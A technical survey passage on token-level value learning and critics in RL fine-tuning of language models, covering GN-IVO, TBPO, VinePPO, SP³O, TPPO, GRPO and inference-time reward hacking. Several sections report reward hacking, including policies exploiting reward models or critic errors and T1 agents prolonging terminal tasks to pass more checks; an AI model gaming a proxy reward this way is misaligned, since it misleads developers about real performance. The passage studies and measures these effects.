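Soft Q-learning, the version of Q-learning for the KL-regularized objective, has to account for the partition function Z(x), which drops out of the DPO loss. Some methods train a network to estimate it. DRO does this for whole answers, training the sum of log Z(x) and the answer's log-ratio to match R/β. OREO estimates a separate value for each unfinished answer. *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (GN-IVO; Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for this network.

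Their starting point is the relation between prefixes and values already present in the token-level reading of DPO:

π_opt(prefix|x) = π_ref(prefix|x) exp(V(prefix)/β)/Z(x)

For each prompt, the method samples K answers from a frozen copy of the current policy, which serves as π_ref for that round. It cuts all K at the same randomly chosen position and computes the ratio ρ_i = π(prefix_i|x)/π_ref(prefix_i|x) for each. The loss is

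−Σ_i u_i log(ρ_i/Σ_j ρ_j), with u_i = exp(R_i/β)/Σ_j exp(R_j/β)

Z(x) is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels in the fraction. If two answers score 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the weights u are 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss moves the two ratios towards those proportions.

The loss has no bootstrapped target, but the KL-regularized Bellman equation still holds by construction. This is because averaging ρ over the next token under π_ref gives the current ρ times the sum of π's next-token probabilities, and that sum is one. Training only has to make the implied values match the rewards.

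Choi and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss recovers the true values up to a constant that doesn't affect the policy. The proof uses the unnormalized weights exp(R_i/β), but the implementation divides them by their sum for stability, which changes the result when the same opening can lead to different rewards. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, another always leads to 0.9, and β = 0.1. The loss in the proof gives the first opening 58% of the pair's weight, because an optimal policy could steer towards the ending with reward 1. Normalizing the weights within each pair cuts that to 37%, so the implementation gives less weight to openings with uncertain outcomes than the theorem implies.

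The text experiments compare values learned with and without a network. The table gives the average reward of each method's best run out of three. The researchers chose β and the other settings. GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, has no critic and instead compares each answer's reward with its group's average.

| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B, assistant | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Llama 3.2 3B, assistant | Llama 3.2 3B, summaries |
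|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRO (value network, whole answers) | 1.17 | 1.83 | 1.32 | 3.10 |
| OREO (value network, every token) | 0.72 | 1.63 | 0.88 | 2.72 |
| GRPO | 1.59 | 1.15 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| GN-IVO, whole answers | 1.45 | 2.15 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| GN-IVO, every token | 1.65 | 2.42 | 3.37 | 3.35 |

Across all three tasks, including a third in which models write prompts for image generators, the token-level network did worse than the whole-answer network in all six comparisons. GN-IVO's token-level version did better than its whole-answer version in five of six. Choi and colleagues conclude that an accurate value for every token is hard to learn with a separate network. That is plausible, but they measured neither OREO's errors nor GN-IVO's implied values. The reward models that supplied the training signal also produced the scores, so part of the gain could come from exploiting those models.

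On math problems, where results can be checked without a reward model, GN-IVO assigns values to whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. After training on MATH, Llama 3.1 8B solved 42.5% of the AMC 2023 competition problems with GN-IVO and 35.0% with GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math 7B solved 62.5% and 60.0%, a difference of one problem, since each problem is worth 2.5 percentage points. On the larger Olympiad-Bench, Llama scored higher with GRPO (18.8%) than with GN-IVO (17.3%).

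### Preferences between single tokens

Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, needs only the preference pairs that DPO uses. It assumes that the preference for one answer over another also holds, with some probability, between their tokens at each position t:

P(a_w beats a_l) = σ(S(s_w,a_w) − S(s_l,a_l))

Here s_w and s_l are the two answers up to position t, and S is a token's score. In the variant TBPO-Q, the score is the Q-value of the reference policy. For a policy that maximizes this Q-value minus the KL penalty at each position,

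Q(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s)

where Z(s) is the average of exp(Q/β) over the reference policy's next tokens. Unlike DPO's normalizer, the two values of Z don't cancel, because TBPO compares tokens that follow different texts. TBPO-Q predicts log Z with a small extra network on top of the language model. The other variant, TBPO-A, uses the advantage as the score, which replaces log Z(s) with KL(π_ref ‖ π) at that position, and estimates this divergence from the two models' probabilities.

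Let m be the difference between the two scores as the model computes them. The method can use any of a family of losses based on Bregman divergences, a general measure of the gap between two quantities. At the default settings, the loss at one position works out to

(e^(−m) − m − 1)/4

averaged over positions up to the length of the shorter answer. Tokens beyond that point get no training signal, so an error near the end of the longer answer goes uncorrected.

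This loss pushes the margin up harder than DPO's does. At a margin of 2, TBPO's gradient weight is 0.28 and DPO's is 0.12, and TBPO's never drops below 0.25. The loss for a recorded pair doesn't limit the margin, so its growth is limited by the single pass over the data and the low learning rate.

Neither variant bootstraps, and the loss does not enforce the Bellman equation between positions. Nguyen and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss gives the optimal policy for their token-level objective if the data cover every possible pair of texts. The proof also multiplies the token-level probabilities to get the probability that one whole answer beats another. If two answers are equally good at each of ten positions, this gives each answer a probability of about 0.001 of beating the other, although the two probabilities should sum to 1. Zhang's result on tilting single tokens also implies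 that the optimal policy for this objective generally differs from the optimal policy for the usual whole-answer objective.

The measured results are better than expected from these objections. The table shows average accuracy on six standard reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. TDPO is an earlier method that adds a per-token KL constraint to DPO.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
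| Fine-tuning | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

Setting the two normalizers equal, which removes the correction for different prefixes, lowered the Llama average to 68.37, so about half of TBPO's gain over DPO depends on that correction. On 200 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, TBPO had the highest length-controlled win rates and wrote shorter answers than the other methods. Its outputs were also more varied than DPO's, so the steady pressure on the margin didn't collapse the policy within one pass. Nguyen and colleagues report no comparison of the predicted log Z or the token scores with actual outcomes.

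### How the methods compare

| Method | Data | Bootstraps? | What holds down out-of-support tokens | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-SFT | Recorded text with rewards | Yes | Low p for unrecorded tokens, and a cap on the decoder's boost | A second copy of the model, also needed for decoding |
| Q-RM | Preference pairs, then the policy's own samples | No | Nothing in the reward model's loss; a KL penalty in PPO | A reward model, plus a critic in PPO |
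| GN-IVO | New groups of scored answers each round | No | Repeated sampling, and a KL penalty towards the initial model | None |
| TBPO-Q | Preference pairs | No | Only the log-ratio to the reference policy | A small network for log Z, during training |
| TBPO-A | Preference pairs | No | Only the log-ratio to the reference policy | None |

Of the four methods, only Q-SFT passes estimates from token to token, so only Q-SFT is exposed to errors that add up along the text. The others use whole-answer labels at every position, which raises the question of how much data such labels require.

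### How much data whole-answer labels need

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study sequences of H decisions, each with a hidden reward between 0 and 1. The learner sees only one noisy label for the total. Their measure of coverage, C, is the largest factor by which the best policy visits any state and action more often than the data do. Their algorithm fits a hidden reward for each step to the labels and combines it with a deliberately pessimistic critic. To get within ε of the best policy's total reward, it needs on the order of

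H⁴ C/ε²

sequences. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, even when C is at most 2, there are only two actions, and every action has a predictable result. Compared with seeing the reward of each step, a single label costs an extra factor of H. Preferences between two sequences give the same dependence on H and C. If ε is a fixed fraction of H, the requirement grows as H², so doubling the length of the text quadruples the data.

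The guarantee also assumes that the learner's networks can represent the true rewards and values. For language, the condition on C is harder to meet than this one, because C compares the probabilities of whole texts. If a policy makes each token of a 200-token answer 1.1 times as likely as it is in the data, the whole answer becomes about 190 million times as likely.

The optimal KL-regularized policy stays much closer to the data. Suppose the reference policy wrote the data, and a share q of its answers to a prompt earn 1 while the rest earn 0. By the formula for π_opt on prefixes, the optimal policy never writes a text more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. A prompt that the model answers correctly 10% of the time needs a C of at most 10, but one that it answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts may need a C of 10,000. These limits hold for the optimal policy, but a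 policy that has learned to choose overrated tokens can far exceed them and write text whose values the labels don't constrain.

Q-SFT and TBPO learn entirely from recorded data and need that data to cover what the tuned model will write. Q-RM trains its scores on a fixed set of preferences, and the policy that then maximizes those scores can move away from that set. GN-IVO draws new answers from the current policy in every round, so an overrated token that starts to appear often will get a new label, but the method has to generate and score those answers.

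Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a sequence succeeds only if all H of its steps do. They prove that an offline learner may need on the order of 2^H labelled sequences for such tasks, even with good coverage and predictable results. For 20 steps, that is about a million. Long proofs and calculations are somewhat like this, since one wrong step can spoil the result. However, the bound describes the worst case for a learner that starts with no knowledge of which steps are sound. A pre-trained model already has a good idea of which steps are plausible and can sometimes correct a mistake later in the same answer.

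## 2024 to 2026: Checking token-level critics against sampled continuations

Researchers who explicitly trained token Q-values mostly judged them by the resulting policies. A more direct check is to have the policy complete an unfinished answer many times, average the rewards, and compare this sampled-continuation estimate with the critic's prediction. From 2024, several groups applied this test to PPO's critic and found that it predicted final rewards fairly well overall but was nearly useless for distinguishing good steps from bad ones within an answer.

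### The critic's job in PPO

In each round, PPO samples answers from the current policy and estimates an advantage for every token. It raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, and a clip limits how far one update can move any token. PPO uses the critic's predictions to tell whether things went better than expected. Let V̂_t be the critic's prediction before token t of a T-token answer, with γ = 1 and a single reward R at the end. The usual estimator, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), is

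Â_t = Σ_k λ^k (V̂_{t+k+1} − V̂_{t+k}) + λ^(T−t) (R − V̂_T)

where k runs from 0 to T − t − 1 and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the advantage of every token before the last is V̂_{t+1} − V̂_t, so it bootstraps entirely on the critic. At λ = 1, the values telescope and leave R − V̂_t. The critic is then a pure baseline, which sets how good an outcome must be to count as better than expected. In the museum example, where "No, it is" has a value of 0.80, the next token gets +0.20 if the answer earns the reward and −0.80 if it doesn't.

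The main experiments below all used λ = 1 and trained the critic to predict the final reward from every position. The training targets therefore involved no bootstrapping and no maximum that could inflate them. The remaining errors come from fitting a network to one noisy outcome per answer.

### VinePPO

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) trained RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) on mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of an unfinished solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. To estimate that probability, they sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. They counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within 0.05 of the sampled value.

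For DeepSeekMath on the MATH problems, the critic's accuracy started low and slowly rose to 65%. The critic often gave high values to nearly hopeless solutions and low values to promising ones. When it scored five next steps sampled from the same starting point, the rate at which it gave the best one the highest value stayed near the 20% expected from random guessing for most of training.

The network's error also grew later in the reasoning, although a nearly finished solution should be easier to judge because its outcome is less uncertain. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the network to rely on memory, while later steps are too varied for that.

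The standard check on a critic, explained variance, would have missed all of this. It is one minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of the rewards, so a perfect critic scores 1 and a constant prediction scores 0. These critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9. If a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, a critic that reads only the problem would score 0.81.

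VinePPO removes the critic. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy samples nine continuations, and their average reward estimates the value of that state. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. This works for text because the model can restart from any prefix. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values and doesn't train the policy on them.

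VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the sampled values 70–90% of the time. Each estimate is an average of nine rewards, so it is a multiple of 1/9 and cannot be within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. The high accuracy must therefore come mostly from states where success or failure is almost certain. Such states are common because most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO with both RhoMath and DeepSeekMath on MATH and GSM8K, and the gap was larger on MATH. Sampling continuations made each training iteration up to five times slower for RhoMath and twice as slow for DeepSeekMath. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a ninth of the steps and a third of the time for RhoMath, and in just over a third of the steps and two-thirds of the time for DeepSeekMath. Accuracy improved as the number of continuations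 rose from one to three to nine.

Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gain to better value estimates, since the two methods share every other setting. But VinePPO also replaces the single outcome R in PPO's formula with an average, which would make it less noisy than PPO even if the critic made no errors. Suppose a step leaves the chance of success at 0.5. With a perfect critic, PPO at λ = 1 still gives the step's tokens an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, depending on whether the solution succeeded. VinePPO gives them an advantage near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

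### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, examined how a critic's predictions change along a single answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with PPO on mathematics problems and sampled 128 to 256 continuations from each of 19 points in 64 answers. The values estimated from these continuations often jumped between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions stayed nearly level and sometimes moved the wrong way. They call this value flattening and saw it in both correct and incorrect answers, at every stage of training they plotted.

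The effect also appeared in FrozenLake, a grid game in which a player tries to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On larger grids, the critic's estimates of the player's chances of success varied more smoothly from square to square and were less accurate.

One proposed cause is the training loss. Every position in an answer has the same target R, and for such a target the average squared error splits into two parts:

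average of (V̂_t − R)² = (average of V̂_t − R)² + variance of V̂_t within the answer

Any variation within an answer therefore adds to the loss. For example, an answer might have four states with true values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, because the model found the key step halfway through. If the answer is correct, the true values have a loss of 0.325, while a flat prediction of 0.55 has a loss of 0.2025. If the answer is wrong, the flat prediction's loss is again lower by 0.1225.

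The flat prediction does worse on other answers that share the opening. If seven of every eight continuations miss the key step and fall to a value of 0.1, an opening value of 0.55 is far too high for those seven. With many answers per opening, the true values would have the lowest average loss. But sampled answers soon diverge, so the critic is trained on only one outcome for most states, which is why the penalty on variation matters.

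The other proposed cause is redundancy. Neighbouring states differ by a single token, so the critic represents them almost identically and their gradients point in nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues measured these gradients and found that they become less similar as the states get farther apart. Training on every position therefore makes many similar updates, which can pull neighbouring predictions together.

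Their fix, SP³O, trains the critic at only three positions per answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth at 95% for answers of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value for every token, and the rest of PPO is unchanged. At the 30%, 60% and 90% positions, where it was trained, the critic's squared error against sampled values fell by 36%, 11% and 21%. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

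The ablations support the fix better than they support the two explanations for it. Three, four or eight positions worked well, and performance fell back towards ordinary PPO at 16 and 64, as both explanations predict. But both also predict that three randomly placed positions should help, because random placement limits the variance penalty just as much and three random positions in an answer of thousands of tokens are rarely close together. Random placement instead gave 36.6%, slightly worse than PPO. Covering the end of the answer seems to matter separately, since repetition rose from 1.1% to 18.3% without the extra position at 95%.

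### Tracking-Value PPO

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with the one behind SP³O, tested whether a critic correctly predicts if the chance of success has risen or fallen. The team took an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at five points in training and sampled 128 continuations at each tenth of every answer. PPO's critic agreed with the sampled values on the direction of change 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one solution, the model went from a correct equation to the false claim that x = 0 was the only answer. The sampled value dropped by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

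Their alternative critic relies on Bayes' rule. With a reward of 0 or 1, V(s) is a probability of success, and each new token is evidence about it. On the log-odds scale, log(V/(1 − V)), the evidence adds up:

log-odds of V(s') − log-odds of V(s) = log( P(a | s, R = 1) / P(a | s, R = 0) )

In the museum example, "closed" follows "No, it is" in 78.75% of the answers that end well and 35% of those that end badly. The ratio is 2.25, and its natural logarithm is 0.81. Adding 0.81 to the log-odds of 0.80, the value before "closed", gives the log-odds of 0.90, the value after it.

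Tracking-Value PPO (TPPO) builds the critic in this form. The network outputs one number per position, and the predicted value is the running total of these numbers, passed through a logistic function to keep it between 0 and 1. Training still uses only the final outcome, now with a cross-entropy loss. An error in one number affects every later prediction, so training adjusts each number using predictions from the rest of the answer. TPPO changes which values are easy to learn but not which ones the critic can express, since a running total can reproduce any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1.

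With eight answers per problem, TPPO raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 34.6% to 41.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. On programming tasks with another Qwen model, TPPO scored an average of 7.0 points higher than PPO.

The critic improved much less than the policy. When Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained different critics for it, the ordinary critic got the direction of change right 50.5% of the time and TPPO's critic 52.7%. When they excluded changes smaller than the sampling noise, the figures were 51.2% and 53.9%. The gap was wider during full training, at 4 to 7 points, but there each critic scored its own policy's answers. Such a small improvement in tracking may not explain the policy's gain of 7 or 8 points in accuracy.

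Wang and colleagues also report that TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when R is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies between them, the prediction doesn't affect the sign of R − V̂. TPPO's sign can therefore count as wrong only where all the sampled continuations match the actual outcome and the reference advantage is exactly zero. Such states were probably more common in the PPO run, where the sampled value didn't change across 41–53% of intervals, compared with 28–33% for TPPO. An ordinary critic can also predict values below 0 or above 1, which can reverse the sign.

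### Warming up the critic in T1

A new critic's predictions can be worse than none. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a 122-billion-parameter model on tasks in a Linux terminal, with up to 300 or more tool calls per task. Their critic was a second copy of the model with an output layer for values. In an early run, they started the critic without preparation, and its explained variance began at −33.6. At that level, subtracting the critic's predictions from the rewards makes their variance about 35 times larger. The explained variance was negative for 30 of the 58 steps they logged.

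The main run started with a critic that had already been trained together with an actor for one pass over about 15,000 tasks, and only the critic was kept. With this warm-up, explained variance never went negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different tasks, rewards and starting models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up. The main run's reward was the number of the task's automatic checks that passed, divided by 20, while the early run's was whether the task succeeded.

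The final range is almost the same as the 0.7 to 0.9 that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured for critics that ranked steps near chance. T1's critic predicted total scores well, but it may have done so only by recognizing tasks with many easy checks. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the ratio of the critic's learning rate to the policy's from 10 to 20. Explained variance rose from −39 to +0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat.

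### Learning without a critic

GRPO has no critic, so it avoids these problems. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in the answer. The group average estimates the value of the prompt, so GRPO behaves like PPO with a critic that assigns the same value to every token in an answer.

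This suggests that PPO with a critic whose values are badly flattened should train a policy about as good as GRPO's, and the average accuracies on mathematics fit this.

| Study and model | PPO | GRPO | PPO with repaired critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
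| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |

GRPO learns a surprising amount from one number per answer. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared every token's probability before and after single GRPO updates. Nearly half the probabilities moved against the sign of their answer's advantage, and successful and failed answers had about the same shares of raised and lowered tokens. This pattern largely disappeared when training used only successful answers.

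They explain this through the network's shared weights. To a first approximation, an update changes a token's log-probability by a sum over all the tokens in the batch, each weighted by its answer's advantage and by how similar its gradient is to that of the token being changed. For two occurrences of the same token, the similarity contains the factor (1 − p)(1 − p'), where p and p' are the probabilities the model gave the token in the two places. This factor is 0.25 if both probabilities are 0.5 and 0.0001 if both are 0.99. Different tokens interact very little, so an uncertain token is influenced mainly by other uncertain uses of the same token.

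Suppose a group has two correct answers with an advantage of +1 and two wrong answers with an advantage of −1. If the word "so" appears in similar places in all four, its updates cancel. A word that appears only in the correct answers keeps its full positive update. In effect, GRPO credits tokens according to how strongly they correlate with success across the group. Cheng and colleagues checked this with sampled continuations and found that tokens whose probability GRPO raised had higher values than tokens whose probability it lowered, in both successful and failed answers. Training on successful answers alone mostly reinforced formatting and template words.

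This credit depends on having several comparable answers with mixed results. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group fail 66% of the time, and the group then provides no signal. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing PPO for terminal tasks, along with the need to repeat long tasks and wait for the slowest attempt in each group. Their GRPO run solved 51.7% of the held-out tasks at both step 10 and step 20, while PPO raised the starting model from 49.4% to 64.0%. However, the PPO run lasted about 110 steps, and its partial credit for each passed check should make identical scores within a group less common.

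Noisy rewards may be another reason to keep a critic. *DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trained dialogue models on unreliable reward-model scores. The baseline's accuracy was 86.3%. GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed to 28.8%, while PPO reached 85.2%. The paper's own method, whose critic predicts a distribution of possible rewards instead of one number, reached 86.8%. A critic therefore prevented the collapse, but training with one brought little or no gain over the baseline.

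### How far a policy can exploit the critic's errors

The policy can hardly exploit a critic that serves only as a baseline. At λ = 1, an error in V̂_t changes the advantage by the same amount whichever token the policy picks at that state. The average effect on the update is that error times

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. Suppose the critic gives 0.9 to every text that continues "No, it is open", when the true value is 0.1. The token "open" still gets an average advantage of 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7, since the critic's opinion of what follows doesn't enter the formula. Its mistake only lowers the advantages of the later tokens, on average by the same amount for every choice.

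The errors still add harmful noise, because a batch contains only one or a few answers per prompt and the errors don't fully cancel. Li and colleagues also point out that PPO updates the policy several times on each batch and clips the changes, so a wrong advantage can alter which changes the clipping blocks. Noise from a critic like T1's unprepared one could obscure the reward, but its errors don't systematically favour any particular text.

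With λ below 1, the advantage depends on the critic's predictions for later states. In the GAE formula, the final reward has weight λ^(T−t) and the critic's later predictions share the remaining weight. At λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only 0.006. The average advantage of the token "open" is then −0.7 + 0.8(1 − 0.95^n), where n is the number of tokens that follow it. Once n exceeds 40, the advantage is positive and PPO reinforces the wrong answer. Lowering λ reduces the noise from the final outcome but makes the policy follow the critic's errors, so it makes sense only with an accurate critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 for PPO and found that 1 worked best.

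Flattening leaves the policy few falsely high values to exploit, because the critic gives every state in an answer nearly the same value. But PPO implementations, including the one in the VinePPO experiments, often rescale the advantages in a batch to a standard deviation of 1. At λ = 0, that would turn small predicted differences into full-sized updates whose sign is correct about half the time.

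An online critic can also correct its own errors in a way that offline learners can't, because it trains on each new batch of the policy's answers. How fast it does so depends on its training target. Wang and colleagues kept λ at 1 for the critic even when they lowered it for the policy, so that real outcomes still set the target. TPPO outperformed PPO at λ = 0.95 and λ = 0.

Refitting can't repair a flawed reward. In T1's runs with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control as agents prolonged their work to pass more checks.

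If the critic is frozen, training no longer corrects its errors. At λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, these errors don't bias the policy gradient, though the gradient should become noisier as the policy moves away from the text on which the critic was trained. That may be why Nikulkov could use a frozen critic in PPO without lowering the scores. With λ below 1, the policy would keep being drawn to texts the critic overrates, because sampling them doesn't change their predicted values. None of the experiments described here used a frozen critic with λ below 1, so this prediction rests on the formulas.

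Guided decoding relies even more heavily on a frozen critic, because a decoder that ranks tokens by predicted value makes the same comparison as GAE at λ = 0 and never uses the final reward. PPO-MCTS showed that a critic left over from PPO training can steer text towards positive or negative sentiment, but the critics in the mathematics experiments would do little to reliably guide a search over reasoning steps.

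## 2025 to 2026: How decoders over-optimize learned token values, and the limits put on them

A guided decoder's frozen value model never trains on the text the decoder writes, so it keeps overrating the same tokens. The decoder also searches at every token, and with 10 candidates at each of 200 positions, it compares 2,000 scores to write one answer. If the value model badly overrates one candidate in a thousand, independently of the others, the decoder will encounter at least one such candidate in 86% of answers. Best-of-10 compares only 10 scores, so the chance is 1%.

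### Why true reward rises and then falls

The most precise account of this problem concerns scores of whole responses. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that sample several responses from a reference model and use a proxy reward to choose one. Each method has a setting, such as the number of samples n, that raises both the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Reward hacking occurs when the true reward, which measures what the developers want, peaks at some threshold and then falls while the other two quantities keep rising.

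They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference model's responses, so that u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n samples then has density n·u^(n−1), an average percentile of n/(n + 1), and a KL divergence of log n − 1 + 1/n. In their toy example, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). It is highest at the 92nd percentile and zero at the very top. Their formulas give these values:

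| Samples n | Average proxy percentile | KL divergence | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 2.71 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.62 | 0.27 |

Using 40 samples instead of four gives about the same true reward, but takes ten times as much computation and moves the output much further from the reference model.

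Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction as the number of samples n grows or has exactly one turning point. The shape depends on whether the true reward rises or falls with the proxy score among the worst-scoring and best-scoring responses. If it rises among the worst and falls among the best, the average rises and then falls. If it rises at both ends, more samples always help. If it falls at both ends, any selection hurts. If it falls among the worst and rises among the best, the average falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.

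The theorem is too broad because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose that responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy ranking and in the top 1% have a true reward of 1, and all others have 0. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 0.41 for one sample, 0.63 for three, 0.29 for 25 and 0.95 for 300, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds for best-of-n when the true reward rises once and then falls along the proxy ranking, as in the toy example.

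### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Best-of-n gives only coarse control over how strongly the proxy is optimized, because n must be a whole number. Soft best-of-n also draws n samples but picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy score), so a small λ stays close to the reference model. This requires tuning both n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which has a single setting, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, takes one more sample than that, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Without any training, it comes very close to the KL-regularized optimum for the proxy percentile reward, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 above the minimum possible at the same average percentile.

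HedgeTune finds the best setting for these methods. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, which might come from a more expensive judge. For best-of-n, it looks for the n at which

average over the selected responses of r_true(u) × (1/n + log u) = 0

The factor 1/n + log u gives the relative change in the density at percentile u as n increases. At n = 12 it is positive above the 92nd percentile and negative below it, so another sample moves probability from below that percentile to above it. When the product of this factor and the true reward averages zero, as it does at n = 12.5 in the toy example, that shift no longer raises the true reward. If the true reward is more irregular, the average can also be zero at a trough, so a developer should check the whole curve.

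In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking at the top. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ scored about 10% higher than best-of-n from around 50 samples upwards. They also trained small proxy reward models on the preferences of a larger one, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, more often when the labels were noisy and there was less data. With others, the true reward fell from the second sample onwards, so the best setting was no selection at all. Where the reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the same peak as best-of-n and stayed almost level afterwards.

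### What carries over to single tokens

A value-guided decoder with guidance strength w makes a soft selection at each token. For one such choice, the calculation that Khalaf and colleagues make for soft best-of-n gives

d/dw (average true value) = covariance of predicted and true value

where both the average and the covariance use the steered probabilities. More guidance helps as long as predicted and true values rise together among the tokens that the decoder currently favours. In the earlier example about museum photos, where the scorer overrated "please", the covariance reaches zero at a guidance strength of about 1.7. The average true value at that point is 0.558, barely above the unguided 0.555.

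The calibration step is harder to transfer to token-level decoding. Best-of-n only returns responses that the reference model wrote, so developers can score one pool of responses and predict the result for many values of n. A token-level decoder writes new text at each steering strength, so developers have to generate and judge responses again for each one. The best strength differs from state to state, but most decoders use the same strength throughout. The true value of a token also depends on how strongly the decoder steers the tokens after it.

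### Shaping the reward as a game

Weak guidance is also a problem, because the KL penalty preserves the reference model's biases. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. A user values these responses at 1 and 2, respectively. With β = 1, the KL-regularized policy chooses the neutral response only 23% of the time, for an average value of 1.23. If the developer instead supplies rewards of 0 and 3, the policy chooses the neutral response 69% of the time, and the average value to the user rises to 1.69.

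They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. The leader chooses a reward between 0 and a cap B. The follower is the language model, which adopts the KL-regularized policy for that reward. The leader wants the highest average of the user's true value U. Raising the reward for answer y changes this average at the rate

π(y|x) × (U(x,y) − average U)/β

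This is positive for answers better than the policy's average and negative for worse ones, so the leader should give B to the better answers and 0 to the worse ones. The dividing line is the average that the resulting policy achieves. No answer can then gain more than a factor of e^(B/β) over another.

With only two answers, as in the political example, shaping the reward is the same as raising the guidance strength, since rewards of 0 and 3 are three times as far apart as 1 and 2. With more answers, the shaped reward removes the differences within each group. The theory also assumes that the reward model gives the user's true values. Exaggerating the reward to correct for the reference model's bias also exaggerates the reward model's errors near the dividing line, and only the cap limits the damage.

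In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate the dividing line from 10 sampled answers per prompt and replace the sharp step with a smooth curve. They train Controlled Decoding's prefix scorer on the shaped rewards, and separately apply the shaping to ARGS, which scores unfinished text with an ordinary reward model. The table shows average rewards on two prompt sets, one about helpful and harmless behavior (HH-RLHF) and one from Reddit (SHP).

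| Model and prompts | No guidance | Controlled Decoding | Controlled Decoding, shaped | ARGS | ARGS, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3 8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | no improvement | not reported | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | no improvement | not reported | 2.97 | 3.29 |

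The same reward model guided the decoder and produced these scores. GPT-4 rated the shaped versions as good as or better than the unshaped ones in 66.8% of comparisons on average. That figure counts ties as wins, so it overstates the lead. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each score 60%.

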